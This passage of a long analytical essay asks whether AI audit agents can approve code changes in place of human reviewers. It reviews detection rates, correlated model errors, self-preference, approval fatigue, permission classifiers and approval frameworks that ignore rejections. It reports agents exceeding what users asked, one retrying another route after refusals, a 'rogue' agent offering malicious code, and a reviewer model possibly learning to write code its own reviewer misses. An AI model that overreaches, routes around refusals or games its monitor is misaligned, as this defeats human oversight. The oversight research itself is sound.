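Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. It also found 64.2% of those discovered only later, which is impressive because the original human reviewers had missed all of them. But performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know about the rest of the project. The agents also did worse on large changes and sometimes relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did.

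If the hypothetical auditor caught 71.9% of faults, about one approved change in 167 would be faulty. A real gate might do worse, because Yang and colleagues count a bug as caught if any of the five comments identifies it, and they do not measure false alarms. A team that blocked every change the agent commented on might block nearly everything.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. The best of nine systems found about a third of 174 known bugs in Python projects. The models probably explain part of the difference, since the strongest was GPT-5.2, and the simplest systems made a single pass over the changed code. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged the tool by its comments would have little idea how many bugs it missed.

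Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not decide what can merge. Their results are a good reason to keep these agents from approving changes, but a weaker reason to keep them from blocking changes, because an agent that rarely blocks sound work is useful even if it misses most faults.

*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests, and none found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers also comment on matters of taste, which makes this result less reliable as a measure of missed faults.

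### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Automated tests are the most common basis for automatic approval, and METR has twice compared their results with human judgement. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four would need another 26 minutes of work each, on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one got the main function wrong.

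The sample was small, and the people judging the code did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger on both counts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

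Some of these changes were merely untidy, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem. Tests can show only that a change meets the requirements somebody wrote tests for. An audit agent might check some of the other requirements, if the maintainers can explain their standards to it.

The models in METR's second study date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so newer agents may do much better. There is some sign that the problem persists. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% in June on a newer benchmark based on maintainers' criteria for merging. But that score is for the benchmark's hardest section, which is a poor guide to ordinary changes.

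Tests can also cause false blocks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, and such tests can reject other valid ones. METR checked 27 of the issues its agents had attempted for this mistake and found it in only one, so it seems to be much rarer there than accepting a faulty solution.

### Why a second auditor may add little

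An obvious remedy for missed faults is to add a second automated auditor. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each auditor misses a share *m* of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means that two auditors' errors are independent, and 1 means that the auditors miss exactly the same faults. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, and the second auditor misses 55% of the faults that the first misses.

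In the invented example, one auditor passed two faulty changes. Adding a second auditor would reduce this to 0.2 on average if the two auditors' errors were independent, but only to 1.1 if their errors were correlated. If either auditor can block a change, and their false blocks are as correlated as their missed faults, the two would also block about 23 more sound changes than one auditor alone. That is about 26 false blocks for each additional fault caught, compared with fewer than three for the first auditor.

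Language models seem to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the two best auditors from rival vendors may therefore provide less independence than a customer expects.

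These percentages show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They can't be used as *ρ* in the formula, because *ρ* depends on how often both models are wrong. A team could estimate *ρ* for its own auditors by planting faults in its code and counting how many each auditor misses and how many both miss.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This suggests that an audit should investigate a lone objection instead of outvoting it. The Claude Code team's reviewer, which posts a suspected bug only if enough agents agree,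 may discard some correct objections. An objection to code is also easier to check than a point of law, because an engineer can often run the program to see whether the objection is right.

Confidence is not a reliable guide either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions and found that models from both companies were often confident in the same wrong answer. The sample was small, and not all the results were statistically significant.

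### Whether models favour their own work

An auditor may be too lenient towards code that the same model wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than other models did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so hiding who wrote a pull request might not help much.

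Detailed criteria do not necessarily stop models from favouring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that graded answers against a written list of requirements, which is close to what an audit agent does. Models may prefer their own answers because the text seems familiar, but when the comparison was limited to the most familiar answers, the measure of self-preference was still 1.48 on programming tasks, where 1 would mean none. On health questions the bias almost disappeared, at 1.03.

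Earlier research may have exaggerated how much models favour their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem is also likely to be bad at judging solutions to it, and its guesses can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

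The remedy depends on why the fault got through. If the agent favours its own work, a team can use another company's model as the auditor, and the developer's logs described earlier are some evidence that this can be worthwhile. If both models misunderstand the code in the same way, the team needs a different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the program.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that getting one agent to investigate better costs less than adding more agents. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Instructions that encouraged a single agent to explore the code improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. There seems to be room for improvement, since Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps.

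### OpenAI's reviewer and its own code

At OpenAI, the same underlying model, Codex, both writes code and reviews it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer, which checks every pull request in the company. They deliberately let it miss some faults so that engineers would trust the findings it did report. In their view, a good comment has a high value on this formula:

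P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would cost $500 to repair later, a comment takes $30 of an engineer's time to check, and a false alarm does another $50 of harm. If the reviewer's estimated probability of a bug is 60%, the comment is worth $300 − $30 − $20, or $250. If the estimate is only 10%, the comment is worth $50 − $30 − $45, or minus $25, and the reviewer should not post it.

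Reporting only likely bugs is sensible for a reviewer that gives advice. But if a team treats a review with no reported bugs as approval, the team lets through every bug that the reviewer suspected but thought unlikely. Before letting such a reviewer approve changes, the team would need to make it report weaker suspicions and accept more false alarms.

Engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that the comments are often useful, but it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but give no figures.

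*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* also describes over-reliance as a serious risk. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer to verify their code, and might assume that code that passed its review was safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many problems still get through, and she did not think over-reliance was a big problem yet. She also said the reviewer's findings can be hard to judge. More than once, she thought a comment on her code was wrong and found out only after an hour's work that it was right.

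Trębacz also worries that, because the same model writes and reviews code, it might learn to write code that its own reviewer does not object to. OpenAI looks for this by comparing the reviewer's comments on code from Codex and from people. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on Codex's changes and 53% of comments on human ones, and OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

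That comparison could easily miss the problem, because the reviewer doesn't comment on faults it can't detect. In a separate test on faults that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of those in Codex's code than of those in human code. Codex's faults may simply be harder to find, but this result would also be expected if the writer and the reviewer had the same blind spots. A better test would be to have people, or another company's model, search a random sample of the Codex changes that the reviewer had passed without comment.

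### How much evidence an approval power needs

Such a sample could also show whether an agent should have the power to approve. Suppose an organisation will allow this only if no more than one approval in 1,000 is bad. It picks approvals at random and has people examine each one thoroughly. If they find no bad approvals among *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of bad approvals is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. With 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%, so the agent just qualifies. A single bad approval would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the organisation would need about 4,700 cases in total, with no more bad approvals, to bring it back to 0.1%.

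The invented auditor would almost certainly fail this test, because about six of its 3,000 approvals would be bad. For the wording of help pages, an organisation might tolerate one bad approval in 100, and 299 clean cases would be enough to meet that looser limit. For the pump manufacturer, human review was worth its cost if more than one change in 200,000 was faulty. Showing that an agent's approvals had a fault rate no higher than that would take about 600,000 clean cases, so this method can't justify letting an agent approve pump software on its own.

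The cases must also resemble the work that the agent will approve, since 3,000 spelling corrections would be little evidence of how well it judges payment software. The bound covers only the faults that the people checking the sample would notice.

For many teams, the main obstacle is time. OpenAI's experiment with approval by default merged about 70 changes a week, so reaching 3,000 cases would have taken 43 weeks, even if people had examined every change. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, and the count would have to start again.

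### Approval that lasts only while the evidence is fresh

Fraud departments have far more cases to learn from, but they often discover mistakes late, for instance when a customer disputes a payment. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a way to decide which transactions software may approve or block without an analyst. A model gives each transaction a fraud score. The software may approve transactions below one threshold and block those above another, and analysts decide the rest. The software may act only where the organisation also has recent evidence that decisions in that score range are right.

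The evidence comes from random audits, which include transactions that the software would otherwise have handled alone. For each possible threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on the error rate from the audits whose results have arrived. It then adds an allowance for how much the risk may have grown since the audited transactions took place. If the total is within the limit managers have set, the software may act. Otherwise the transactions go to analysts.

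In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited transactions were fraudulent, or 1.28%. The method's upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, higher than a simple 95% bound because the method tests many thresholds over many periods. Managers had set a limit of 2% and made no allowance for change, so the software could approve transactions in that range. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions, and 1.48% of the approved ones turned out to be fraudulent. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of those the software had approved.

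The audits in this example were about 15 days old on average. If managers had thought the risk might be rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, they would have had to add 0.15 points, for a total of about 2.06%. The software would then have lost its authority over that range, though it might have kept a narrower one.

Deng tested the method on four sets of data. The table shows the average share of transactions that the software could handle alone, depending on how quickly managers assumed the risk might grow:

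| Data | Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | No growth | 1% of the limit per period | 2.5% per period | 10% per period |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Online payments (periods of a day) | 2% | 84.4% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| European card payments (an hour) | 0.1% | 67.4% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (a time step in the data) | 2% | 81.3% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 0% |
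| Synthetic account applications (a month) | 2% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The periods differ in length, so the rows are not directly comparable. The last row was a surprise because Deng had predicted that an allowance of 10% would send every application to an analyst. The result suggests that no single figure is a safe cut-off for every organisation.

When Deng applied the stricter 0.1% limit to all three sets of real transactions, the automated share fell from 84.4% to zero for online payments and from 81.3% to 3.4% for Bitcoin. Slower results also reduce automation. With 20% of Bitcoin transactions audited, the share fell from 75.3% when results arrived immediately to 42.4% when they took seven periods.

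Auditing more transactions can reduce people's total work or add to it. For online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions when the organisation audited 5% of them, because there was too little evidence to automate more. At an audit rate of 10% they reviewed 23.2%, but at 30% the audits took up so much time that the total rose to 37.6%.

The method also assumes a maximum rate of change, which the audits cannot check. Deng proves that without such an assumption, the past record is compatible with every current automatic decision being right and with every one being wrong. In simulations where the current risk was just above the permitted level, the method wrongly authorised automation up to 4% of the time when the assumed maximum was correct, but up to 61% of the time when it was half what it should have been. Whoever sets this maximum is therefore accepting part of the risk.

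Also, the limit is on the number of cases, not the amount of money involved. Fraud's share of the automatically approved card payments was about three times as large by value as by number. Deng simulated the audits and the delays, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real analysts, who make mistakes and have backlogs.

Software teams would find this method harder to use, because a fault in a program may stay hidden for years and most teams have far fewer changes to sample than a bank has payments. But they could still make an agent's power to approve changes expire unless new evidence supports renewing it. For example, a team might let an agent approve changes to its help pages for 30 days each time a sample of its approvals shows no errors.

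## Whether a human approver catches what the machine misses

Spot checks of an agent's approvals, like any rule that leaves the last word to a person, work only if that person notices the agent's mistakes. Critics say that human sign-off is often a formality. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes people who click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to judge the work as the loop's "decorative trim". On this view, the machine's reliability is a large part of the problem. If a system is right 99.7% of the time, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs a week will encounter a mistake only about once every three weeks, and meanwhile her colleagues may see her checking as a nuisance.

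### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Psychologists studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before people used language models at work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The pump company's safety director would have made an error of omission if the audit agent had raised no finding about a low battery and the director had therefore never asked about one. Errors of omission are the main danger when an agent reports that everything is fine, because the report gives the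 approver nothing to examine.

The bias varies in strength. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Experts doing realistic tasks from their own field showed much less bias, or none. An engineer who knows her product may therefore do better than many experiments suggest.

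Many policies allow governments to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that if people can't do this as intended, the condition gives the algorithm unearned legitimacy, because it reduces scrutiny without addressing the original concerns. A company could do something similar by letting an agent audit its payment software on the grounds that a manager signs every release, although nobody has checked whether she ever catches the agent's mistakes. She might also be blamed for those mistakes. How far Green's criticism applies depends on how well the approvers do their job, which an organisation can measure.

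### How often people approve what they should refuse

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these prompts cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

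A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

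Anthropic also ran the same commands past the classifier in its new "auto mode", an AI system that reviews each command and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 89% of them. The combined results were:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

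The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught six of them, or about 5%. If people had caught these at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17. These commands may have been harder to recognise. Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is a poor result for human approval, but Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of her work might notice a command that deletes it. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, so the two error rates don't give a full comparison. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

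People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were not approving everything by reflex. Some of their apparent mistakes are debatable. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

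Automated advice can mislead experts too. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across an important threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. The new errors affected only about 7% of the assessments, but on this measure the experts would have done slightly better without the advice.

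Reviewers may also respond to the wrong information about a change. Most of the 239 software practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. But in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), researchers varied the labels on pieces of code, most of which contained planted bugs, and found that the author's seniority biased people's ratings but the label for AI use did not. A team therefore can't assume that marking code as AI-written will make people read it more carefully.

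### More changes than people can read

These experiments gave each person only a few decisions that mattered, but at work the number of decisions is growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 of their pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

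The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

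The number of unreviewed changes grew even faster than these percentages, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It seems that people could review only so many changes carefully and approved the rest.

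However, the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that it would not reveal hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its developers' use of it, so other companies may see a smaller effect.

Public projects show a similar lack of review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

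Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjusting for contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it, rather than AI authorship directly. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request, including those without AI.

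A team can estimate whether it has enough reviewers before requiring human approval. OpenAI's experiment with approval by default merged about 70 changes a week. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take over 23 hours. An engineer with five hours a week for review could examine 15 of the changes properly, or spend about four minutes on each of the 70.

### Evidence that people do catch faults

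Some human reviewers evidently check changes before approving them. The project maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

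The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records that a human maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code offered by an AI agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that a student had warned the maintainer.

The type of decision seems to matter as well. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably concern taste or a misunderstood request rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which the user can compare with what she wanted, whereas a prompt to run one command may give her very little to judge by.

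### Whether the decision takes effect

An approver's good decision helps only if the software carries it out. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approvals and rejections have their intended effect. They gave each of three AI models 100 retail customer-service cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model handled every case twice from the same starting point, once after an approval and once after a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions went ahead, and the models completed the work in 293 of the 300 approved cases.

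In one of the seven, a model cancelled one order and then asked again about cancelling a second, which the customer had already approved. In another, the model found that an exchange would change the price and asked the customer to confirm, which seems right. Carrying out only part of what was approved can be dangerous when the action is a safety measure. If the pump company's safety director approved the withdrawal of two faulty versions and an agent withdrew only one, patients would still be at risk from the other.

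Approvals can also get lost in the framework, the software that runs the agent and passes on people's decisions. When Deng and colleagues approved two cancellations in a single reply in Google's Agent Development Kit, the framework carried out only one of them in each of the three tasks they tried. Another framework, CrewAI, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions because it did not resume them properly after a pause. It had still stored the approvals, so a manager who looked only at the record would have seen nothing wrong.

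A third framework, Agno, acted on an approval after the condition for it no longer held. Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer on condition that enough money stayed in reserve, then let another payment reduce the balance. The transfer still went ahead in all four of these tests. A gate that checks each action again just before it happens, as Faramesh does, could prevent this.

Some rejections also failed to stop the action. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links apps and AI models into automated sequences. Of the 59 workflows in which they could compare approval with rejection, four carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked whether the person had approved or rejected it, so one sent the customer a reply, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its route for rejected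 items but then marked the item as approved.

Deng and colleagues chose their cases to find failures, so these figures don't estimate how often approvals fail in practice. But all four faulty workflows had an approval step, so confirming that a workflow has one isn't enough. A team can test the step by rejecting a harmless change and checking that nothing happens. It should also approve two changes at once, and restart the system between an approval and the action.

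### What researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to give the approver information that doesn't come from the agent's account of its work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that handles supplier invoices. The user wants to send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an approver who sees only this request can't tell that it breaks the user's instructions.

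Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
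| The details, the user's instructions and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Linking the events may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure, and the analysis was exploratory. Approvers also refused sound requests slightly more often and took about twice as long as with the shortest version. In real work, where unsafe requests are much rarer, people might be less alert than these volunteers.

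The linked version also depends on software to find the relevant events. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Approvers would have had no warning about the rest.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that AI agents had done to people's files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. Many users had switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts. Others had approved commands whose effects they could not see. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so an approver needs to see which files it would change.

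*Trusting the Tool* mentions another tested remedy, having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, but the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still gave up some correct ones. A code reviewer could do this by writing down her concerns about a change before opening the agent's findings.

Reducing the number of prompts has worked less well. Yan gave a second group of people an AI filter that handled eight of the 18 actions by itself and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who judged every action. A third group wrote standing rules, such as always asking before spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action.

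People personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so their rules were not mainly to blame. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Fewer prompts might still help over a long working day, since Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and Anthropic's testers got worse after dozens of prompts. But a team that cuts prompts should check whether people use the time they save to examine the remaining ones.

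The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the medical experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The comparison was descriptive, covered a small number of cases, and didn't test whether people are more willing to refuse when they have more time.

### What is still a proposal

Some designers want people to make fewer but larger decisions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes that fixed rules should block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest, so that people decide only the rest. An organisation could go further and ask a person to approve a whole plan or a weekly release. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans is encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether people catch more dangerous faults when they review plans than when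 they review commands. A fault can also appear in work that follows a sensible plan.

An approver also needs to be able to say no. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The Mondaq commentary proposes agreed procedures for stopping an agent when something looks even slightly wrong, with managers who treat stopping as normal. This seems sensible, because a reviewer who finds a fault an hour before a deadline may not report it if she expects trouble. But it remains a proposal, and an organisation could adopt the procedure on paper while rewarding people for approving quickly.

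Another proposal is to plant known faults among the changes that people review. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can measure how well people review, but not that it improves their reviewing. Reviewers who know that some faults are planted might stay more alert because they would meet faults more often, but they might also learn to recognise the planted ones and pay less attention to everything else.

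The measurement alone would be useful, because an organisation could answer Green's criticism with evidence about its own approvers. But collecting enough results would take time. If a reviewer caught ten of 20 planted faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The organisation would also have to make sure that a planted fault couldn't reach users even if she approved it. Anthropic did this by changing only the words on the testers' screens, so nothing dangerous ran even though most of them clicked "approve".

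## Whether a person can answer for a risk that a machine assessed

Even if better tests one day showed that an audit agent catches more faults than any human approver, many people would still want a person to accept the remaining risk. They argue that accepting a risk for others is a value judgement, and that the people at risk must be able to challenge it. Somebody also has to face a penalty or pay compensation if something goes wrong, and a machine can do neither.

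### Whether a value judgement needs a person

In the invented pump example, no test could settle whether fewer false alarms were worth a few late alarms. Even so, a machine wouldn't necessarily choose worse than a person. An AI system could ask thousands of patients and nurses what they would prefer, and might weigh their answers more fairly than a safety director worried about her budget.

The argument therefore has to be about authority. Judging correctly what patients want doesn't entitle someone to decide for them, just as a surgeon who is right about an operation still needs consent. The safety director doesn't have the patients' consent either. Her authority comes from the company, which may sell pumps only under laws that the patients' representatives passed. A high accuracy score is not enough to give a machine the same authority, but a legislature could in principle grant it, so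 this argument doesn't permanently rule out letting machines accept residual risk.

### Whether anyone can challenge the decision

A nurse or a patient's family may ask why the company accepted late alarms. An audit agent could answer immediately, perhaps more clearly than the director. Language models and people can both give plausible reasons that had no influence on their decisions, so this flaw is a weak reason to prefer a person's answer.

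It matters more that somebody is obliged to consider an objection and able to change the decision. A company could let software accept some risks and give everyone affected a right of appeal to a person. That might be enough for a bank whose software decides which cards to accept without a PIN, since the bank can refund a customer who loses money. An appeal is of little use to a patient already harmed by a late alarm. If the harm would be irreversible, the need to let people object is therefore a good reason to have a person make the decision beforehand, but it is a weaker reason if the organisation can put the harm right.

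### Whether an organisation could answer alone

An organisation can pay a fine or compensation without naming any individual as responsible. It usually has more money than its employees, and it remains after they leave. Making it solely responsible would also stop managers from blaming a junior colleague. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving that anyone was at fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

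The prospect of paying compensation may not stop a bad release. Suppose a company would earn $2 million by releasing an update a month early, with a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $50 million. The expected cost of an accident is $500,000, so the company gains on average by releasing early, although the people who might get hurt gain nothing. A named person who has to explain the decision may be less willing to take that risk.

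Naming someone in advance also helps investigators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible. One engineer may have chosen the audit agent, another written its instructions and a third ignored its warning, so each can plausibly blame the others.

However, a signatory who is personally blamed for a bad release, but never for injuries that continue while a repair waits, will refuse releases too often. A reasonable division is for the organisation to pay compensation and for the named person to make and explain the decision. She should face a personal penalty only if she acted badly, for instance by signing without reading the evidence.

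### Matthias's responsibility gap

Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person could not have known what the machine would do. Matthias made this objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. Operators can normally meet these conditions because the manual describes how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not part of a candle's normal operation.

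This division doesn't work for machines that learn while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building. One day an executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias thinks that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do. Society must either stop using them, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

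He also rejects the remedy of having an expert verify the machine's output. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. The same applies when a team uses an audit agent because its engineers can't read every change.

One reply is that accepting a risk doesn't require predicting individual cases. The safety director doesn't know which patient's alarm will be late, but she knows roughly how often alarms will be late and can decide whether that is tolerable. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That seems too demanding, since no surgeon or conventional pump offers that guarantee either. He also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without adequate warning of its dangers.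 People can make an informed decision to use a machine even if they can't foresee everything it will do.

This reply works only if somebody has measured how often the machine is wrong, for instance by planting faults. If the vendor then replaces the model without telling the director, the measured error rate may no longer hold, and it would be unfair to blame her for relying on it. But the vendor chose to change the model, and a manager may have chosen a contract that allowed it, so others can still fairly answer for the result.

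Some harm will remain that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. A company could likewise insure against its audit agent's mistakes, so that injured people receive compensation even when nobody is at fault.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

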